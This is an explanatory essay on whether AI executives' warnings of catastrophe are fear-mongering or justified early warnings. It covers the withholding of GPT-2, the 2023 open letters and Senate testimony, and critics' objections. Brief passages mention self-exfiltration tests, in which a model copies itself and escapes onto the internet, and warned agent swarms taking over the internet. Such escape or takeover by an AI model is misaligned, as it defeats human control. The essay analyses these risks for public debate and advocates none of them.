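# AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe: the charge of fear-mongering and the case for warning early

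## What was warned, who objected, and how a warning can be judged

Since 2019 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and some of the researchers whose work made AI possible, have warned that it could cause mass harm, mass unemployment or human extinction, while continuing to build it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that, as Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* notes, ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 the same three backed slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, which Amodei calls pacing. Critics call this fear-mongering. Defenders answer that a person who sees a serious risk should raise it before it is certain, and that giving the warning can be right even if the harm comes late or never.

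"AI leaders" here means the executives and founders of the leading AI companies, together with the few researchers whose warnings carry similar public weight. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Extinction risk" is the risk that AI kills all or nearly all people. "Existential risk" also covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and some people use it more widely still. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that researchers who study AI's present harms apply the word "existential" to threats against particular individuals or communities, so two speakers can mean different things by the phrase. A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks such a catastrophe is likely.

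### The people and what they have at stake

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jack Clark co-founded it and for years led its policy work. Altman heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where Amodei and Clark both worked before Anthropic. Hassabis, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, heads Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, fell out with it, and now owns a competing model, Grok.

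All five can gain from talk of catastrophe. According to Bristow and colleagues, such talk makes a company's technology sound powerful, gives executives influence over the rules, helps with hiring because the work seems momentous, and encourages investment. News outlets gain as well, since drama draws readers. Academics who raise the risk in good faith may therefore serve corporate interests without meaning to. But a company that calls its own product deadly also invites regulation and can make investors nervous. Lennard (2026), who criticizes the executives in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings.

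Geoffrey Hinton has no AI company to promote. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and he left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) uses cases like his to argue that commercial motives cannot explain the warnings. He adds that Amodei was debating the risk with other worried people in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in the technology industry. In 2015, Altman told a conference that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. This history makes it hard to believe that the executives invented their fear to sell shares, but it does not show whether the fear is accurate or whether sincere speakers also choose to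 voice it when doing so is profitable.

The critics have interests too. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which supplies the chips for much of the industry and has become the most valuable company in the world (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He expects the need for computing to grow perhaps a billionfold, according to the Chinese journalist 董 in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, and an agreed slowdown would threaten that market. LeCun, once chief AI scientist at Meta, now runs AMI Labs, an AI company that Alexander says is worth $3 billion. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, teaches AI to large online audiences and invests in AI start-ups. David Sacks is a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI "czar" and later as co-chair of the president's science council.

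Three other critics do not fit that pattern. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, doubts that present methods will produce reliable intelligence but wants strict regulation. His public standing rests partly on those doubts. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a public dispute, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee, is president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal and a frequent critic of AI hype. Gebru and Whittaker do not sell frontier models, but they have a stake in which dangers count as urgent. Bristow and colleagues describe a common complaint among researchers who study present harms, that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from their subject. Some researchers who study extinction risk dispute that any such imbalance exists.

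So nearly everyone in the argument would gain something by winning it, which is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) likewise says that the executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may still be deadly.

### Five objections that do not fit together

The hype objection is that warnings of danger advertise how powerful the product is. The distraction objection is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does now. A third objection is that warnings help with regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example through rules that only large firms can afford to meet. The track-record objection is that people who warn have been wrong before and so deserve less belief. Some critics also hold that fear itself does harm. *Enough predictions*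 (Scribner, 2026) reports Huang's example of a young person who skips college because they believe AI will leave no jobs.

People who agree on almost nothing else make these objections. Gebru and Sacks both accuse the companies of seeking regulation for their own benefit, but they mean opposite kinds of regulation. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said the companies were lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Sacks thinks they want too many restrictions. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that when he attacked proposals to treat Chinese open models as tainted by theft, he said Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition". Either accusation could be true of a given company on a given bill, and we can tell which only from the text of the bill and the company's lobbying.

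Sacks and Gebru are closer on the remedy than on the diagnosis. Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, to discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Gebru also wants existing law to hold the companies liable. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, worries about regulatory capture too, but concludes that government should regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

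People also use the word "distraction" for different purposes. Lennard uses it to defend attention to data centres and military AI, and she finds it suspicious that the executives spoke up just as opposition to AI's visible harms was growing. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reports that in the same month Huang, whose company's chips fill the data centres Lennard wants people to look at, called fears about existential threats a distraction.

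The objection that the warnings are hype conflicts with LeCun's criticism of them. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the executives' warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". An executive could intend a warning as an advertisement and have it fail badly, so hype might still explain the motive, but it can't also describe the results well if LeCun is right. The critics also disagree about AI itself. Gebru thinks the executives present faulty, unreliable systems as all-powerful, while Huang thinks the systems are powerful and that engineers can make them safe. These two objections contradict each other, so a reader can't simply add them together as two votes against the warnings.

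### Raising a harm, giving it a probability, giving it a date

Much of the confusion comes from treating a warning as a single claim. A speaker can raise a possible harm, attach a probability to it, and name a date by which it will arrive. Raising a harm responsibly requires a believable account of how it could happen and no good reason to rule it out. Giving a probability requires some basis for the number. Naming a date requires knowing how fast the technology will improve and how fast people will adopt it, which is usually what speakers know least about.

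In 2016, for example, Hinton said that medicine should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, because deep learning would do the work better within five years, or perhaps ten. He was right that software could learn to read scans and that this could put jobs at risk, but wrong about the timing. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists, and Huang says, in 董's account, that demand for them has risen because AI lets them handle more cases. Huang has a stake in the question, but even by his account machines now do part of the job. A medical student who took the possibility seriously in 2016 had good reason to learn about the software, but one who avoided radiology because of the predicted date gave up a career that still exists.

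Probability estimates of AI catastrophe are less reliable than their precision suggests. Scribner reports that Hinton has put the chance of AI causing societal collapse at 10 to 20 percent, but calls such figures a "wild guess". Alexander cites a range of 10 to 50 percent from him for the destruction of humanity. Estimates this wide and changeable are more a sign of worry than a measurement of risk. Bristow and colleagues note that critics from several camps have called p(doom) subjective, alarmist and unscientific. There is some evidence that the worry is widespread outside the companies. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Agreement among many experts doesn't turn their guesses into measurements, but it does make the worry harder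 to explain as one firm's sales pitch.

Each objection also needs to be matched to the claim it addresses. Huang's "0% chance" that the world ends by 2030 disputes a prediction with a date, and he granted in the same interview that concerns about AI safety are legitimate. Ng's best-known objection is that worrying about hostile AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He has also said that the future is too uncertain for such concerns to be useful. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey written to rebut the sceptics, reply that people can prepare for things that are hard to predict. They repeat a better version of the analogy, in which people are already planning the move to Mars and nobody has asked what they will breathe. This reply counters the claim that preparation is pointless, but it doesn't support anyone's percentages or deadlines, and Ng's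 point about uncertainty still applies to those.

The track-record objection depends heavily on how firmly the speaker spoke, and a little arithmetic makes this plain. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the true chance of a catastrophe by some date is 10 percent or 1 percent. The date passes quietly. On the first view the chance of a quiet outcome was 90 percent, on the second 99 percent, so confidence in the higher figure should fall from 50 percent to

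0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48 percent.

That is almost no change. If the higher figure had been 90 percent, the same quiet outcome would have cut confidence in it from 50 percent to about 9. Low probabilities barely build a track record, unlike firm predictions with dates, which build one quickly. This is fair to a careful speaker, but it also lets a careless one keep saying "10 percent" for decades without much risk of embarrassment.

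Some warnings have a condition as well as a date. In September 2026, Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). If companies do so and no takeover happens, the outcome won't show whether his warning was right.

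### Two disputes

People who argue over the warnings are often arguing about two questions at once. The factual question is whether the warnings shaped public fear and public policy. Evidence on this includes polls, the timing of events and the history of particular laws. The normative question is whether the warnings were justified when the speakers made them. That depends on what a speaker knew or could have known, how bad the harm would be, and the downsides of the warning itself. Warnings can have a large effect or none, whether or not they were justified, so evidence that AI leaders frightened the public does not show that they were wrong to speak.

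Knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge whether a warning was justified. A false alarm is a warning, foolish or reasonable, after which the predicted harm does not occur. A doctor who orders tests for chest pain has made no mistake if the heart turns out to be healthy. Defenders of early warning apply the same reasoning to very large harms, where even a small chance may justify precautions. They must also account for the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. The preparedness paradox is a problem for critics, because a warning that prompts successful prevention looks like a false alarm afterwards.

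Sincerity is a separate matter from both disputes, and outsiders can judge it only indirectly. The most useful evidence is a costly signal, an act by which the speaker stands to lose something. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. People do not usually risk that much money for a view they do not hold, though they sometimes risk it for a mistaken one.

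### Questions for each case

The charge of fear-mongering and the case for warning early can be tested more closely by asking the same questions about six cases, from OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold a language model to the calls for a slowdown in late 2026.

1. What did the speaker predict, for when, and how firmly? Newspaper headlines often drop a "could" or a condition, so the original wording matters.
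2. Who objected, and why? The objector's own interests belong in the answer.
3. What followed in policy? A law that comes after a warning may have had other causes.
4. What happened to the prediction? It may have come true, failed or remained open, or people may have acted on it and made it impossible to check.
5. What did the warning cost or earn the speaker? Lost sales and lost shares count here, and so do investment, influence and favourable rules.

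## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any English text. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in writing from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story that included a biologist from the University of La Paz. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half its samples were reasonable.

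AI researchers usually put such models online for anyone to download. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The announcement, whose authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, gave no probability or date for these harms. It called the decision an experiment, said OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

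Little of this doubt reached the headlines. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, told readers of the Independent that OpenAI considered the software too dangerous to make public. WIRED titled its article *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*. The words "too dangerous" appear nowhere in OpenAI's announcement, but a laboratory that withholds a program because people might misuse it can expect that summary. OpenAI had also briefed a handful of journalists in advance, according to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral study based on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

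### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI named its plan "staged release". It would publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2 and study the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full version with 1.5 billion in November.

Between stages of the release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would build an equivalent, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already out. Its staff watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It also gave four research institutions access to the larger models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing and got fairly consistent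 propaganda for each.

Detection was another concern. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest model about 95 percent of the time, but judged this too low for the tool to work alone. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

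The plan also depended on other laboratories holding back, as the start-up Hugging Face did. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, in about two months, and at first gave the large version only to researchers who asked by email. In June a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and meant to publish it. He kept his copy private after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but that habits of caution would matter for later systems.

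In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. Google had given them free computing, which one of them described to Shevlane as good marketing for Google's chips. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 delayed malicious actors from downloading a comparable model by four to seven months, and calls this a partial success. When OpenAI released the full model in November, close equivalents were already public. OpenAI said it was completing its plan in order to give the field a full test case of staged release, but a senior member of staff admitted to Shevlane that the rival models had influenced the decision.

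### What OpenAI found

OpenAI released the full model with a report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which described "minimal evidence of misuse". The researchers had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written the code to do it. Most of these people understood little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted it, which would mean that the warning had briefly drawn potential misusers' attention to GPT-2. They also conceded that they could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing, which public forums are unlikely to reveal.

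The report also describes a test of whether people believe GPT-2's stories. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain took the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and OpenAI had each of the three larger versions continue it 300 times. Software removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each version, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

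| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | not tested |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the last one. That was reasonable as far as it went, since the full model added little to what was already public. But the significant jump came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had released two months before the October date on Kreps and McCain's results. OpenAI had some warning from an earlier test, in which 72 percent of readers in one group found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 articles. In the August post announcing the 774-million version's release,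 OpenAI said such results made it more cautious.

The readers' comments may reveal more than the scores. One rejected a story because it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others excused errors, or believed a story because it matched their opinion of President Trump. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written it. This shows that people will accept a fabricated story. The test did not measure whether a campaign of such stories would change anyone's vote.

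### The objections, and a rehearsal as the answer

Machine-learning researchers were often hostile, while policy specialists were mostly pleased, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The most common complaint was that OpenAI wanted publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised the critics' claim as being that the model was nothing special and that secrecy could only generate hype. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, agreed that the technique was not new but thought the critics had missed the point, because most people did not take the danger seriously until they saw what the technique could do. Some critics also suspected a financial motive, since OpenAI was then moving away from its non-profit form and raising capital.

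Shevlane's interviews give some support to both sides. A senior OpenAI employee, whom he calls Cameron, remembered people urging the laboratory not to release the model before the November 2018 US elections. That was months before the announcement, so at least some of the worry was not staged for reporters. But Cameron also recalled reading a Google post that mentioned generating long, realistic articles, and concluding that OpenAI should "try and frame this" first. Both are later recollections from someone with a reputation to protect. Shevlane adds that a laboratory can hardly announce a new danger without also claiming a new achievement, which makes it easy to accuse any such warning of hype, honest or not.

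Critics who cared about open science made a more practical case. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that other scientists could not check or build on results they could not reproduce. The digital-rights group EFF wanted at least academics to have the full model. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive. Howard put the cost of training an equivalent at about $100,000. A foreign government could easily afford that but a small university group could not, so secrecy might hinder defenders more than attackers. This objection has held up, and Shevlane, who is broadly sympathetic to OpenAI, also thinks that a better way of giving researchers access would have strengthened the scheme.

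Zhang also thought the danger exaggerated. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once people know about them. Photoshop, he argued, had not ruined society, because everyone had learned to doubt photographs. He noted that GPT-2's unicorns had one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and he judged none of OpenAI's samples good enough for direct misuse. He later corrected the article because he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples, and the right ones were closer in quality to OpenAI's selection. He wanted to make the technology's power as widely known as possible, which the alarming headlines arguably helped to do. He accepted that a short delay with a fixed end date could be reasonable. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, disputed the common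 assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

OpenAI answered that it was practising for the future. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. Cameron said more bluntly that if laboratories did not start changing their habits while it still seemed "like a big joke", they would not be ready in five years, when it mattered.

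This is a good reason to rehearse, and it holds even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. But OpenAI gave both rehearsal and fear of misuse as reasons, and the public mostly heard the fear. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The argument can also defend the decision after almost any outcome, as justified caution if harm occurred and as good practice if it did not. A fairer test is whether others adopted the practice.

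OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media in June 2019 and worked with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, on publication rules, but CSET found no firm agreement among researchers by the end of the year. OpenAI itself went further with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which it offered through an online service that it controlled. The service let OpenAI watch for misuse and also served its commercial interests.

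### What became of the feared harm

The feared flood of fake news from GPT-2 did not come. The program was too erratic to save a propagandist much work. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model probably does not explain the outcome, because the flood still did not come after November 2019, when anyone could download it.

Later models were used for propaganda and spam. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a website tied to a Russian influence campaign before and after it began using OpenAI's GPT-3. With GPT-3, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is close to what OpenAI had described in 2019, though it came about four years later and with a stronger model. Researchers at Columbia University and the security firm Barracuda estimated that by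 April 2025 AI was writing about half of the spam the firm caught, but only about 14 percent of the more targeted emails in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or a boss. These figures are approximate because they rely on software that guesses whether a machine wrote a message.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, treats the use of AI in scams and fraud as well documented but finds little systematic data on how common or serious it is. On political manipulation, it describes experiments in which AI-written text changes people's minds as effectively as human writing does, but it finds that real-world use remains limited. The 2019 concern was therefore right about the kind of harm, most clearly for spam and fraud. The timing was wrong if OpenAI expected GPT-2 itself to do the damage. There is no evidence yet that AI-written text has distorted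 public debate on the scale that the headlines implied.

Critics have nonetheless made GPT-2 the standard example of a false alarm. They say that OpenAI declared the program too dangerous to release, then released it nine months later, and that nothing happened, so the next such announcement can be dismissed. The comparison came up when Amodei's company, Anthropic, restricted its Mythos model in 2026. The critics' account relies on the newspapers' wording and leaves out OpenAI's stated doubt. But OpenAI acted on its fear in public and briefed reporters beforehand, so it is partly responsible for the impression. Some researchers foresaw this cry-wolf effect. One, whom Shevlane quotes, wrote in 2020 that people would "just stop taking us seriously" if the field warned of human-level AI after every breakthrough.

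## The open letters and Senate testimony of 2023

Few people outside computing ever used GPT-2. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached a mass audience within weeks. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, AI leaders and researchers gave three warnings that went far beyond spam and fake news: an open letter asking for a pause, Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate, and a one-sentence statement about human extinction. The people behind these warnings predicted different things and disagreed about what to do, though critics often treat the warnings as a single campaign.

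### A request for six months

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). Elon Musk's foundation is a major donor (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. It became public at the end of March.

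The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI work could continue. The letter said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories could not agree quickly. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-made material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied that this point had come.

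The letter contains very little prediction. In its best-known passage, FLI asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. FLI gave no probability or date for any of this. The letter's firm claims were about the present, chiefly that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. Readers could easily mistake the questions for forecasts, and many did, but questions cannot be checked against later events.

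The request was more definite, but it did not say how to measure a system's power. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google before moving to Hugging Face, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute answered that the amount of computation used in training was a good enough stand-in, so a pause could apply above some threshold.

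More than 1,000 people had signed by the time the letter made the news, among them Musk, Bengio and Gary Marcus. FLI's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added names. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis did not sign, and few people at the leading laboratories did.

### What the signatories believed

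For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories why they had signed the letter. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT, sending 143 emails and receiving 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 people and gave the others written forms.

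Almost none of the 37 signatories had much hope for a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One person had not read the whole letter. They signed anyway because they wanted AI development to slow down, or hoped to get the attention of regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter would help companies justify being cautious.

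Their own worries were mostly about nearer-term problems, including misinformation, fraud with cloned voices, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs, low pay for workers who label training data, and the power of a few companies. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), complained that a civil engineer would not simply build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1 percent chance of it would be reason enough not to build stronger systems.

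The study was coursework that had not been peer reviewed, and only about a quarter of the people contacted replied. Signatories with reservations may have been the most willing to talk. The study doesn't establish what share of all the signatories feared extinction, but it shows that a signature is weak evidence of agreement with the text. Marcus gave a similar account to the Senate in May. He said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", had signed to draw attention to the problem, and would rather pause the release of AI products to huge audiences than pause research.

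FLI could not fairly claim that every signatory was an expert who feared losing control of civilisation. But the signatories whom critics accused of ignoring present harms had often signed because of those harms.

### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows how reluctant Altman was to describe the worst case. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied that he expected GPT-4 to automate some jobs away, but that better ones would follow. Marcus then told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman answered that his worst fear was that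 the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

In that answer, he did not mention extinction, give a probability or say when the danger would arrive. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost any task, might take a long time and that he was not sure. He came closest to a dated warning when he discussed the 2024 US election and called AI's power to persuade and mislead voters one of his greatest concerns. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 suggests that this danger has so far proved smaller than he feared.

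Altman's proposals were far more specific than his warning. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, such as showing that it could not copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would check the results. The law could set its threshold by computing power, which is easy to measure, or by abilities such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, which Altman thought more accurate. He wanted to exempt small companies and open-source developers.

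Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". OpenAI was asking for strict control of products that nobody had yet built, which makes sense if the gravest danger lies ahead. The proposal would also have exempted the company's popular product, ChatGPT, although Altman supported other measures for current systems, including labels on AI-generated images and outside audits.

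Senator Josh Hawley doubted that a new agency would work. He said that industries usually capture the agencies meant to control them, and he wanted to let injured people sue instead. Marcus also warned of regulatory capture. Blumenthal said that companies would "run circles" around an agency without enough money and scientists. IBM's Montgomery opposed a new agency because existing ones could already act against harms such as election misinformation. Attention to present harms can therefore suit a company too, since it gave IBM a reason to resist a new regulator.

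Altman rejected the pause. He said that the standards a model had to meet were what mattered, and that a six-month stop would leave everyone asking what to do when it ended. But he said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months.

The hearing raised Altman's standing. Senators praised his openness, and Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run the proposed licensing agency. Altman replied that he loved his current job. Marcus, a critic who sat next to Altman, said Altman's sincerity about his fears was plain to see. That judgment carries some weight coming from him, but a speaker gives up nothing by appearing sincere, and the licensing plan would have put little burden on OpenAI unless Congress passed it.

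### Twenty-two words on extinction

The third warning came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. More than 350 people had signed on the first day, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Barto, so at least one of the people who had complained to the MIT students about careless engineering was willing to warn of extinction. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign, and the center noted that none of Meta's leaders had.

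The sentence contains no date, no probability and no account of how AI might kill everyone. It is a claim about priorities rather than a prediction, and it could be right even if the chance of extinction is small. It also includes no proposal for a particular law or action, an omission that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose was deliberate. "A very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and signatories who disagreed about the remedy could still agree on the concern. He called the statement a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced such worries only in private.

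The 30 May statement included no remedy, which made it easier to sign but also made a signature less informative. Executives could sign without giving up or promising anything. Google had announced three weeks earlier that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and Hassabis, whose laboratory was building it, could sign without slowing that work. Hinton, by contrast, had just given up his job at Google. The statement did at least show that fear of extinction was not confined to a few outsiders.

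### The case that this is a distraction

The first organised reply to the pause letter came from people whose work FLI had cited in it. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), about the harms of large language models, and FLI's first footnote cited it as evidence of AI's "profound risks". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the harms are "real and present" and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to demand transparency, hold companies accountable and prevent the exploitation of workers.

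They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking. But they complained, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and turned the discussion to imaginary "powerful digital minds". Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people don't have. On this view, the letter's focus on machines escaping human control drew both attention and responsibility away from companies causing harm today, such as one that sells a biased hiring program.

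A 2023 editorial in Nature added two political arguments. The first was that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that this picture lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies AI's social effects, told the journal that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

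Three years later, Kayser-Bril (2026) made the accusation much more directly in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated decisions. Tobacco companies defended themselves by calling for more research into the harm their product was doing. He argues that AI companies have found a better method in talking about enormous harms their product might do later. In early 2023 European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the AI Act, then under negotiation, threatened company profits. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the people who built the systems could control them. Kayser-Bril concedes that a secret plan is unlikely, and thinks the executives kept telling the story because they saw that it worked.

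He cites no document in which an executive describes such a strategy, so his argument rests on timing and on who benefited. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to make the objection testable by setting out its steps. Risto Uuk works for FLI, so they are not neutral judges, but their reconstruction is clear.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
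   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders aim their legislation at possible future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

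For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Critics don't need all four, though, because any one of them could draw attention away from those harms if it were large enough.

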